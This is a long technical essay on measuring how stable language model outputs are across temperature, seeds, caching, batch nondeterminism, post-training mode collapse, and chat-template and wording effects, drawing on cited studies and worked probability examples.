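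A sweep still has some value when the service ignores the setting being varied. Suppose an evaluator ran a prompt 20 times at each of three temperatures and got the same answer all 60 times. If the service ignored the temperature, all 60 runs used the default, and the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the model gives that answer more than 95% of the time at the default temperature. The evaluator can report strong repeat consistency, but has no evidence of sampling invariance.

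### Stored responses

Repeated runs can also agree because of caching. Some gateways and testing programs save each response and return the saved copy when they receive a request they treat as identical, so ten runs may contain one generation and nine copies. If the cache compares the prompt and all the settings, the model generates a new response at each temperature, and only the repeats at the same settings are copies. If the cache compares only the prompt, every run in the sweep returns the same saved response.

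*Prompt caching*, which many providers offer to cut costs, doesn't cause this problem. It reuses computations on the beginning of the prompt, but the model still generates a new response.

Sampling at temperature 1 rarely reproduces a long text exactly, so ten identical paragraphs at that temperature probably came from a response cache. Identical one-letter answers could come from a cache or from fresh sampling, so the evaluator should turn caching off or check that each response has its own identifier and a plausible generation time. Adding a random string to every prompt also prevents cached responses, but it changes the prompt, so any variation in the answers could come from the string.

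### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

Conversely, outputs can change even when every setting stays the same. In theory, greedy decoding always produces the same text for a given prompt, but in practice the logits can differ slightly from run to run.

The cause begins with rounding. A floating-point number has a limited number of digits, so the processor rounds after each operation, and the order of additions can change the sum. In an extreme example from a discussion of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1. Subtracting the large numbers first, as in 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), gives 0.1.

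A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and its parts can finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), a programmer who quoted a post by Thinking Machines Lab at length, reports that the usual computation of a model's logits contains no step in which this order affects a sum. Given exactly the same batch of inputs, the processor would produce the same logits. The lab therefore rejected finishing order, a common explanation for randomness at temperature zero, as the main cause.

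A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to save time, and the size of the batch changes with how busy the server is. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up a sum differently depending on the batch size. According to maximalfocus (2025), a blog that summarizes the post, a different division changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, and the tiny differences accumulate through the network. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits because other people sent requests at the same moment.

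Most of the time this has no visible effect. If one token leads another by 3 points, a shift of 0.003 leaves it far ahead. But if the two leading tokens have logits of 12.500 and 12.498, the same shift can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token every time the server is in that state. Sampling at temperature 1 would hardly change, since the first token's probability would move from 50.05% to 49.98%.

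Longer outputs are more likely to change between reruns. If numerical noise changes the selected token at one position in 1,000, a 1,000-token response changes on about 63% of reruns.

The remedy is to write kernels that add in the same order for every batch size. Morph (2026), a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs with ordinary kernels and a single output with batch-invariant ones, at an overhead of about 34%. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can accept that overhead, but a user of a commercial API controls neither the kernels nor other users' traffic.

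### How much outputs vary

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, made an early systematic measurement. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, both with and without worked examples in the prompt, and ran each combination ten times at temperature 0 with top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. They then counted the questions on which all ten runs agreed, first by the extracted answer and then by the exact text. The results with worked examples for an easy task, following directions to see whether a path returns to its start, and a hard one, college mathematics, were:

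| Model | Navigation, same answer | Navigation, same text | College math, same answer | College math, same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4% | 46.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 86.0% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.4% | 64.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 84.8% | 50.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Ten-way agreement is a strict standard, because one deviating run breaks it. A model that gave its usual answer 95% of the time on every question would give the same answer in all ten runs on only about 60% of questions. The changes still affected scores, and on some tasks a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Longer outputs agreed less often, as expected if each additional token adds a small chance of divergence.

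Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, since other companies hosted the models. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs were deterministic. They tested only one model on one machine, but the result fits the later explanation that shared servers cause the variation.

Agents' runs can diverge much more, because each of their many steps depends on the results of earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with solutions checked by automated tests. Each model ran with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps. Each of the six combinations ran ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at zero, for 60,000 attempts in total.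 Within a single configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

In all six combinations, the standard deviation of scores across runs was at least as large at temperature zero as at the recommended setting. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions. Some of this variation may come from the software environment, such as the timing of a tool's response, rather than the batch effect.

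Three of the combinations illustrate how hard it is to attribute a difference to temperature:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Solved at that temperature | Solved at zero | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | about 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 | about 2.2 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | about 0.5 |

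The last column shows each difference divided by the uncertainty that remains after averaging ten runs per setting. Temperature has a clear effect on DeepSWE, a borderline one on Qwen, and no sign of one on Devstral. With one run per setting, an evaluator could have found that Qwen did 3.8 points better or 6.6 points worse at temperature zero, depending on the runs.

Devstral's results on individual tasks also varied considerably, even though its overall success rate hardly changed from one attempt to the next. At a temperature of 0.2, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% in all five. It would therefore solve about 27% of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

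### What each error does to a stability claim

When a setting is ignored, behavior falsely appears invariant to it, and averaging more runs strengthens that impression because the samples all come from the same distribution. Outputs can also vary at temperature zero, so some or all of a difference between two settings may be variation that would have appeared without any change of setting. In the Beacon check, for example, the single items that GPT-4o and Gemma lost between temperatures 0.5 and 1.0 could easily be variation of this kind. Likewise, a refusal that flips at temperature zero doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the request or the settings.

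Several runs at each setting, including temperature zero, give a baseline for judging differences between settings. Sending the requests in random order keeps server load from changing along with temperature, as it would if all the requests at one temperature went out on a quiet night and all those at another during a busy afternoon.

The two errors can also look alike. R1's varying answers at a nominal temperature of zero could be mistaken for numerical noise, even though its decoder was sampling normally. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a setting took effect just because outputs change during a sweep, since the amount of variation has to change with the setting.

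### A positive control

A *positive control* is a test case in which the effect under study should appear if the method works. For a temperature sweep, it is a prompt that reliably gets varied answers, such as a request to name a random animal in one word. The evaluator runs it many times at each temperature and checks that the answers become less varied as the temperature falls.

Suppose a model has four possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1. The softmax formula predicts the shares at other temperatures:

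| T | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 28% | 23% | 16% |

In 50 runs, the first answer should appear about 39 times at T = 0.2 and 20 times at T = 1, a difference of more than four standard errors. At T = 2 it should appear about 16 times, and chance alone often produces a gap as large as the one between 20 and 16. The control should therefore include a low temperature, or it may fail even when the setting works.

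The control prompt has to be routed the same way as the real test. Akimitsu notes that OpenRouter by default spreads requests for one model across several providers, which may run it differently. Fixing the provider removes that uncertainty. To check the seed setting, the control prompt should give varied answers across seeds and, apart from numerical noise, the same answer when a seed is repeated.

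Mixtral's score in Beacon stayed at 96% across temperatures, but its error types changed at the highest one, so at least one answer letter must have changed. That doesn't prove that the higher temperature reached the decoder, because Mixtral 8×7B often changed its answer even at temperature 0 in the measurements by Atil and colleagues. Asking for a random animal 50 times at 0.5 and 50 times at 2.0 would probably have shown whether the setting had any effect.

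Passing the control shows only that temperature affects the output on that route. The service may still apply a hidden top-p cutoff that leaves the control prompt with several possible answers and the test prompt with one. If the control fails, the evaluator should pool the runs and report consistency across repeated runs at the default setting.

### Models with locked settings

If a model doesn't accept a temperature setting, researchers can still run it repeatedly at the default. These runs represent actual use better than they did when users could change the temperature, because every user of that API now gets the default. If 100 runs on one prompt all show the same behavior, its probability under those conditions is above 97%, with 95% confidence.

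Outsiders can also vary reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, with "high" as the default, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five for that model, from "low" to "max". Effort changes how much text the model generates before its answer, so it is not a sampling setting. Varying effort tests whether a behavior stays the same with shorter or longer reasoning. If a model gives the same advice after a few lines of reasoning as after several pages, the advice does not depend on the longer reasoning. The agreement could still be explained by a wide probability gap that existed from the start.

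A sweep across effort levels needs its own control, because Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much it reasons, and "low" and "max" might produce similar amounts of reasoning on an easy question. The number of reasoning tokens, where the service reports it, shows whether the levels differed. Gateways can drop this setting too. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its main reasoning-effort parameter for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate "verbosity" parameter did change the effort. A sweep of the main parameter on those models before that date would have shown stable behavior because the effort never changed.

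Some of the more informative tests can't be run on these models. Anthropic does not let developers supply the opening of Claude Fable 5.2's response, so evaluators can't use the usual method of fixing a first sentence and sampling continuations from it. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model locally has no such limits and can also read its logits, configure the decoder and fix the order of the arithmetic, but the results apply only to that model and don't replace a test of a commercial one.

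## Questions and models that leave little room to vary

If the temperature setting works and a model still gives the same answer every time, one answer must have nearly all the probability. Sometimes this happens because the question has only one right answer. Any competent source will name Paris as the capital of France, so getting that answer 50 times shows only that the model can recall this fact. Post-training can also concentrate probability on one answer, even when many others would be just as good.

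A question's *task entropy* is the entropy of the answers that competent sources would give. It measures how much variety the question itself allows. The question "What is the capital of France?" has a task entropy close to zero. A request for a random whole number from 0 to 100 has 101 equally good answers, so its task entropy is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.999 on one question. On another, it gives the number 97 a probability of 0.70 and splits the remaining 0.30 equally among the other 100 numbers.

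| | Capital of France | Random number |
|---|---|---|
| Task entropy | about 0 bits | 6.66 bits |
| Model's entropy at T = 1 | 0.01 bits | 2.87 bits |
| Chance that 20 runs agree at T = 1 | 98% | 0.08% |
| Chance that 20 runs agree at T = 0.5 | over 99.9% | 96% |

At T = 0.5, an evaluator would probably see perfect stability on both questions. On the first, the model's low variation matches what the question allows. On the second, the model's entropy at T = 1 is 3.8 bits below the task entropy, and that shortfall isn't due to the question.

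### The history of mode collapse

The random-number example comes from a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared davinci, an OpenAI model that had only learned to predict text, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model strongly favored 97. On other number prompts, the tuned model's most likely answer typically had a probability of 10% to 70%.

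The tuned model also repeated itself in prose. When janus asked it at temperature 1 whether bugs are real, it gave nearly the same paragraph each time, to the effect that the question has no one answer. Many tokens had a probability above 99%. janus called this *mode collapse*, after a common fault in an older kind of image generator.

The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the first model is trained to produce responses with a high reward. janus later added a correction after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 this way. OpenAI then disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case human demonstrations and model outputs that human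 raters had given top marks. Some of those outputs may have come from models trained with RLHF, so the correction did not fully rule out RLHF as a cause.

In 2023, other researchers replied that RLHF had no special tendency to cause collapse. They tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it did not settle on 97. On one of their prompts, the untuned model had the lowest entropy. They also pointed out that RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution, which should preserve some of that distribution's variety.

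How much variety the penalty preserves depends on its size. If *r(x)* is the reward for a response and β is the strength of the penalty, the distribution that best balances the two is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds against another by e⁵, or about 148. The reward also applies to one response at a time, so the model gets no extra reward for producing a varied set of answers.

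Critics of the reply objected that next-token entropy can be high even when the content is repetitive. janus retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when it accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model's text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such stories can vary widely in wording, and so have high token entropy, even though they all end the same way.

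Another researcher proposed that fine-tuning mostly scales up the logits. On this view, a tuned model learns to stick to the answers it would give at temperature zero, since those are the most likely to be right, and so behaves much like an untuned model at a low temperature. If fine-tuning multiplied every logit by a factor *k*, setting the temperature to *k* would undo it exactly.

janus had tried raising the temperature. At 1.4 the responses about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense, but until then they stayed close to the usual template. No single factor fits both results well. A factor much below 1.9 would have produced noticeably more varied text at 1.4, and a larger one would have kept the text coherent at 1.9. The researcher who proposed the scaling account had in any case allowed that fine-tuning does something more sophisticated. janus also found that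 the two models ranked the numbers in unrelated orders, which scaling would rule out, but this is weak evidence because text-davinci-002 descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002.

### Robustness or low entropy

Evaluators can describe the same narrowness as a strength. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested whether sparse models, which use only part of their network for each token, become less reliable as the temperature rises. Three models attempted 240 arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures.

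| Model | Type | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B | sparse, base | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | dense, instruction-tuned | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | sparse, instruction-tuned | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

Only the base model got worse, and Grover concludes that instruction tuning makes models robust to temperature. Grover acknowledges that the study had no dense base model, so sparseness may have contributed to OLMoE's decline. The decline was also small, about five problems per run. The scoring took the first integer in each response as the answer, and OLMoE almost never replied with a number alone. A response that began by restating the problem would usually have counted as wrong, so some of the decline may come from how OLMoE laid out its responses.

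Every setting in the test either left the models' distributions unchanged or sharpened them, so the word "robustness" wrongly suggests that the models withstood a disturbance. Accuracy would be expected to stay flat from greedy decoding to T = 1 if the distributions were already concentrated, and Grover offers "probability concentration" as a possible explanation. A concentrated distribution doesn't imply competence, since Qwen got about 88% of the problems wrong at every temperature.

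Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this concentration with a *branching factor*. If H̄ is the average entropy per token, using natural logarithms, then

$$B = e^{\bar{H}}$$

A branching factor of 3 means the model is as uncertain at a typical step as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall, and in some cases lowered it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 12 allows about 62 billion continuations, while 1.2 allows about six. Changing the decoder makes little difference when there are so few alternatives to add or remove.

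Yang and colleagues also started base models' responses with a few words in the style of an assistant, and the branching factor dropped quickly. They hypothesize that post-training mainly steers a model toward openings such as "Sure", which lead to narrow paths that the base model already contains. If so, a base model can look varied or narrow depending on how its response begins.

The two readings make the same prediction about changes in temperature but different predictions about other changes. If training had made a model generally robust, its answers should also stay the same when the question is reworded. If the answers are stable only because the model has low entropy on that prompt, that stability is no evidence of how it will respond to a reworded one.

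### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

A model that has learned to answer correctly will vary less, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated this effect from a real loss of variety. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, and sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity of meaning among all outputs and among only the correct ones. A loss of diversity among the correct outputs can't come from the removal of errors.

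| Task | Share of the lost diversity that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, most of the apparent collapse in diversity came from fewer mistakes, though the correct solutions were still fairly uniform in program structure. On IFEval, most of it came from a loss of acceptable alternatives. Reporting only that outputs became more alike therefore combines an improvement with a loss, in proportions that depend on the task.

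The study also bears on the old argument about RLHF. One line of Olmo models learned to reason from examples written by two other models, and lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning. A second line, which learned from a broader set of examples, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The two lines are not independent, because the second started from a fine-tuned model of the first, but the comparison makes it hard to blame one training method for loss of diversity in general.

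*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) traces the cause to DPO instead. In one series of models, the share of questions on which all ten responses fell into a single group rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Another series that included DPO ended at only 0.5%. Model families differed even more. The share was 28.5% for the tuned version of Qwen3-14B, up from 1.0% for its base version, but only 1.0% for a tuned Mistral model. Knowing that a model was post-trained is therefore not enough to predict how narrow its responses will be.

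Liu's main test used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. At T = 1, all ten responses formed one group on 40% of the questions, compared with 62% at T = 0.3 and 38% at T = 1.5. These numbers depend on the grouping method, which compared pairs of adjacent words. When responses were grouped by similarity of meaning instead, the share at T = 1 was 79%.

The questions on which all ten responses agreed had the same agreement score, so the score could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The entropy of individual tokens separated them slightly better than chance. Karouzos and colleagues found a related problem on TruthfulQA, where the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than the single greedy answer. They attribute this to models settling confidently on the misconception.

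### The Artificial Hivemind and its re-evaluation

Narrow output is most revealing on questions with high task entropy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real user queries that have no single right answer. They chose 100 and sampled 50 responses to each from every model, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They then used an embedding model to turn each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

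For 79% of combinations of model and query, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues then switched to min-p sampling at a temperature of 2.0 to encourage variety. Even so, 81% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Pairs of responses to different queries typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar responses. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses appeared to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For a typical query, the 50 most similar responses came from about eight models. The paper concluded that changes to decoding could not solve the problem and that developers would have to change how they train models.

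In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a re-evaluation that used some of the original data. They objected mainly to the comparison with different queries. Two answers to one query share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, so almost any coherent writer would score far above 0.2. They proposed a harder comparison, between responses to the same query that express different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief. They identified such pairs by having a language model label the main idea of each response and, separately, by clustering the embeddings.

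| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same query and model, min-p | – | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea. But the original pairs passed that threshold 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. For 61.2% of the original pairs to pass, between 43% and 52% would need to share an idea even if every pair that did scored above 0.8, and more if some scored lower. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different sets of queries and different decoding settings, but it suggests considerable repetition.

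Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the description of two clusters, finding one dominant image and many rare ones. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the original data from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, which makes it a favorable example for the hivemind claim.

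Even after the correction, a rate of 80% or 90% for one image is very high. It is not known whether the rate would be lower among people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so human writers might favor it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also disputed the conclusion that the remedy must come from training. They reworded the request in five ways, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeling model could classify. The gain is modest, because the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly and more responses became impossible to classify. Still, the result shows that changing the prompt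 can shift a distribution that stays stable when the decoder changes.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline", and call the two groups of metaphors "visual clusters". With these changes they accept the limits of the comparison, but the measured similarities are the same as before.

### Choosing a reference distribution

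The dispute arises from the lack of a *reference distribution*, the spread of answers to expect if the model didn't have the claimed disposition. Without one, an evaluator can't tell whether a stable result is surprising.

Suppose a model advises a user with chest pain to see a doctor in all 50 runs, and an evaluator concludes that the model is disposed to be cautious. If 98% of competent advisers would say the same, a model that gave each answer as often as they do would still have a 36% chance of giving this advice in all 50 runs, so the result is very weak evidence for the evaluator's claim. If the question were instead about a mild ache on which advisers split 60–40 in favor of seeing a doctor, such a model would give the cautious answer in all 50 runs only about once in 120 billion attempts. The same 50 answers would then be good evidence that the model is more cautious than the advisers.

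*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares how varied responses are from 23 open-weight models and from people, using human answers from a public collection written by volunteers. The comparison covers 390 prompts in 13 languages, with 50 responses per model and about three human answers per prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people.

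The gap between one model and several people is 0.200, but the comparison is uneven. One person would probably vary less than a group, but nobody can ask the same person the same question 50 times with no memory of the earlier answers. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and gives a gap of 0.093, a little under half as large. Davey and colleagues defend the larger figure because many users consult a single model when they would otherwise hear from many people. Neither figure supports a claim about how variable a model is compared with an individual person.

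The models also wrote about four times as much as the people. To check whether length explained the result, Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters and compared the responses by the four-character sequences they shared. The gap hardly changed. Basque was an exception, because people's answers there resembled one another more than different models' answers did. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages such as Basque and Japanese, which made them look diverse.

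The base model is a better reference for a claim about what post-training did. It shares the tuned model's architecture and pretraining data, so comparing the two largely controls for these factors. But a base model may ignore the instruction and ramble, as OLMoE did, and some of its variety then comes from failures that are not worth preserving. Karouzos and colleagues addressed this by comparing only correct or acceptable outputs, which works where correctness can be checked. Outsiders generally can't test the base models behind the strongest commercial models.

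Comparison with other post-trained models can test a claim that one model differs from its competitors. If every model recommends seeing a doctor for chest pain, that advice doesn't distinguish any of them. However, their agreement can't be used to measure the task entropy, because the models may share training data and habits. If twenty-five models all compare time to a river, the comparison could reflect a human convention or a bias the models share.

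Pairs of responses with different ideas show how high a similarity score can be even when the content differs, which helps an evaluator interpret the scores. They don't show how often two independent writers would have the same idea, because the method selects only pairs with different ideas. Models also wrote the pairs, so the reference scores include any similarity within a topic that comes from a shared style. An evaluator would therefore use the pairs to set a threshold, then use responses from people, a base model or other models to judge how often scores should exceed it.

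### What kind of disposition a collapsed distribution is

A narrow distribution can itself be a disposition, such as a tendency to name 97 in 70% of runs of a certain prompt. It is harder to determine how far the tendency extends beyond that prompt.

janus found that slight changes to the prompt usually left text-davinci-002's preference for 97 in place, but an entirely different prompt often shifted it to another number, typically 33 or 42. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the model favored the highest number. When the prompt imitated a Python program that generates random numbers, the distribution became relatively flat. The disposition to say 97 is therefore specific to one family of prompts and would be a poor predictor of how the model handles randomness elsewhere.

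The response about bugs recurred in a wider range of contexts. When janus altered the text partway through and let the model continue at temperature zero, the model usually returned to the same conclusion. After janus inserted a sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, the final sentence still matched the original word for word, though a larger change led to a different ending. The model also gave nearly the same response when janus asked whether AIs are real. Returning to a conclusion after an edit is better evidence of a disposition than repeating it at several temperatures, because the edit puts the model in a context it would not have produced itself. The evidence comes from one model and a handful of examples.

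A model can also give a stable answer because it reports its uncertainty the same way every time. If it considers a statement 80% likely to be true, it could answer "yes" on 80% of runs and "no" on the rest, or it could answer "probably" on every run. The second policy is more useful to someone who asks only once. It has zero entropy over answers, but an evaluator would be wrong to take that as a sign that the model is certain the statement is true.

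The most general candidate is a tendency to settle on some answer, regardless of which one. Karouzos and colleagues found that models with low diversity on one task tended to have low diversity on the others. They also made the reasoning models answer without their usual chain of thought, which lowered accuracy on the harder tasks but did not restore the diversity of the final answers. Because this narrowness persists across tasks and formats, it is a better candidate for a property of the model than any single answer. It also makes a repeated answer weaker evidence that the model favors that answer in particular, since the model would have repeated some answer anyway. To distinguish the two tendencies, an evaluator can ask for a random number in ten differently worded prompts, sampling each one several times. A model that favors 97 will keep giving it, while a model that only tends to settle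 on some answer may give a different number for each prompt and repeat it just as reliably.

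## Answers fixed by the chat template or the wording

If a model keeps giving one "random" number for one wording of a request and another number for a different wording, its answer depends on the prompt and hardly at all on the sampling settings. Changing the seed or the temperature does not change the logits at the end of the prompt. The model computes those logits from all the text it receives, including the chat template, any system message, the earlier conversation and the user's message. A new template or wording therefore gives new logits, and no formula predicts them from the old ones.

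Suppose A leads B by 5 points under one wording of a question, and B leads A by 5 points under another. Under either wording, the leading answer has a probability of more than 99.99% at T = 0.5, 99.3% at T = 1 and 92% at T = 2. An evaluator who tests these temperatures with only the first wording will conclude that the model is disposed to answer A, while one who uses only the second will conclude the opposite from equally consistent data.

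Users collectively get an average over wordings. If a share *q(w)* of them word the question in way *w*, the model answers A at the rate

$$P(A) = \sum_w q(w)\, P(A \mid w)$$

A sweep on one prompt estimates *P(A | w)* for only one wording. If the two wordings above are equally common, the overall rate is 50%, even though each looks stable by itself. An evaluator can separate variance due to wording from variance due to sampling by testing several wordings, but not by adding runs on one wording.

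### The chat template

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured how much the chat template narrows a model's output. They gave five small instruction-tuned models the same requests both in the full chat template and as bare instructions. The nine tasks covered commonsense answers, story completion, and open-ended requests for news, travel destinations and books. Every run used the same sampling settings, a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.9.

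For the commonsense and story tasks, Yun and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts. Their diversity score was one minus the average cosine similarity between responses to the same prompt. For the open-ended tasks, they generated 1,024 responses, had GPT-4o extract one label from each, such as the destination, and computed the entropy of the labels. In three of the tasks the scores were:

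| Model | Short stories, template / bare | Travel, template / bare | Books, template / bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 / 0.38 | 1.31 / 2.50 | 1.49 / 4.03 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.39 / 0.56 | 3.87 / 3.73 | 4.45 / 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 / 0.37 | 1.02 / 3.37 | 4.30 / 4.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 / 0.47 | 2.51 / 2.89 | 2.29 / 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 / 0.37 | 1.65 / 3.23 | 2.61 / 4.34 |

The bare instruction gave the higher score in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The four exceptions, all by small margins, were Tulu on travel, Qwen on books and news, and Llama on writing a sentence from given words.

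The paper defines its entropy score so that it cannot exceed 1, but all the travel and book scores are above 1, so they are probably ordinary entropies. If they were computed with natural logarithms, Qwen's travel scores would correspond to about 3 equally common destinations with the chat template and 29 without it.

Yun and colleagues generated 1,024 headlines from a request for random news and sorted them by topic. The bare instruction produced a mix of topics, including sports, health and politics, but with the chat template the headlines were overwhelmingly about science. An evaluator who reran the templated prompt at several temperatures could easily have concluded that the model is disposed to write about science.

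Yun and colleagues tested which part of the template matters by removing it in steps on three models and three tasks. They first replaced the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout, then kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant", and finally left just the instruction. Diversity rose only modestly until the last step, so even plain-text role labels narrow the output.

Over the first 50 tokens of responses to 128 instructions, next-token entropy was already lower with the chat template than without it. Raising the temperature increased diversity in both conditions, but much less with the template. A temperature sweep with the template will therefore show more stability than the same sweep without it, even though the weights are the same.

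The extra variety without the template could be worse output, since these models learned to respond inside one. Yun and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned. It solved 39% of grade-school math problems with the template and 24% without it, and a reward model gave its templated responses to 805 general questions higher ratings. On Python functions, however, the model scored 16% with the template and 30% with the bare instruction.

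They also fine-tuned a version on plain instructions, with no markers or role labels, and tested it in the same format. Its responses were more diverse than the templated version's on eight of the nine tasks, and it solved 44% of the math problems and did better on the general questions. So some of the extra variety is compatible with good responses. The comparison also suggests that the narrowness arises partly because the model learns in training to associate the layout of a dialogue with a certain kind of response.

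In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) removed the template from the metaphor experiment at the center of the Artificial Hivemind dispute. Fourteen models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, again at a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.9. With the template, most responses described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, responses also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The size of the effect is uncertain because Kwon and Zou present a two-dimensional plot and examples rather than counts, and a plot of the same kind led to the disputed claim of two clusters in the original study.

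Their main experiment shows that removing the template also changes the task. Given "Let's think step by step." inside a template, models often asked what the user would like to think through. Without the template, sixteen models treated similarly neutral openings as the start of documents and continued them with computer programs, mathematics, fiction and religious text. About 6.8% of these outputs contained long stretches of repetition. A bare prompt therefore has its own effects on the output and doesn't give a neutral view of the model.

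*As a Language Model* (2026) makes the same comparison to study how models refer to themselves. It reports that the template switches a model's self-referential voice, and that adding a particular direction to the model's internal activity reproduces the switch. In that case, the template's influence can be seen in the internal activity before the decoder draws any token.

### Question order and paraphrases

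Users word their messages differently even when evaluators keep the template constant. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested how much the surrounding text affects a model's description of itself. They gave open models with 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters two standard personality questionnaires, with 71 statements in total. Each model saw one statement at a time and rated from 1 to 5 how well it applied to the model. The earlier statements and ratings stayed in the conversation.

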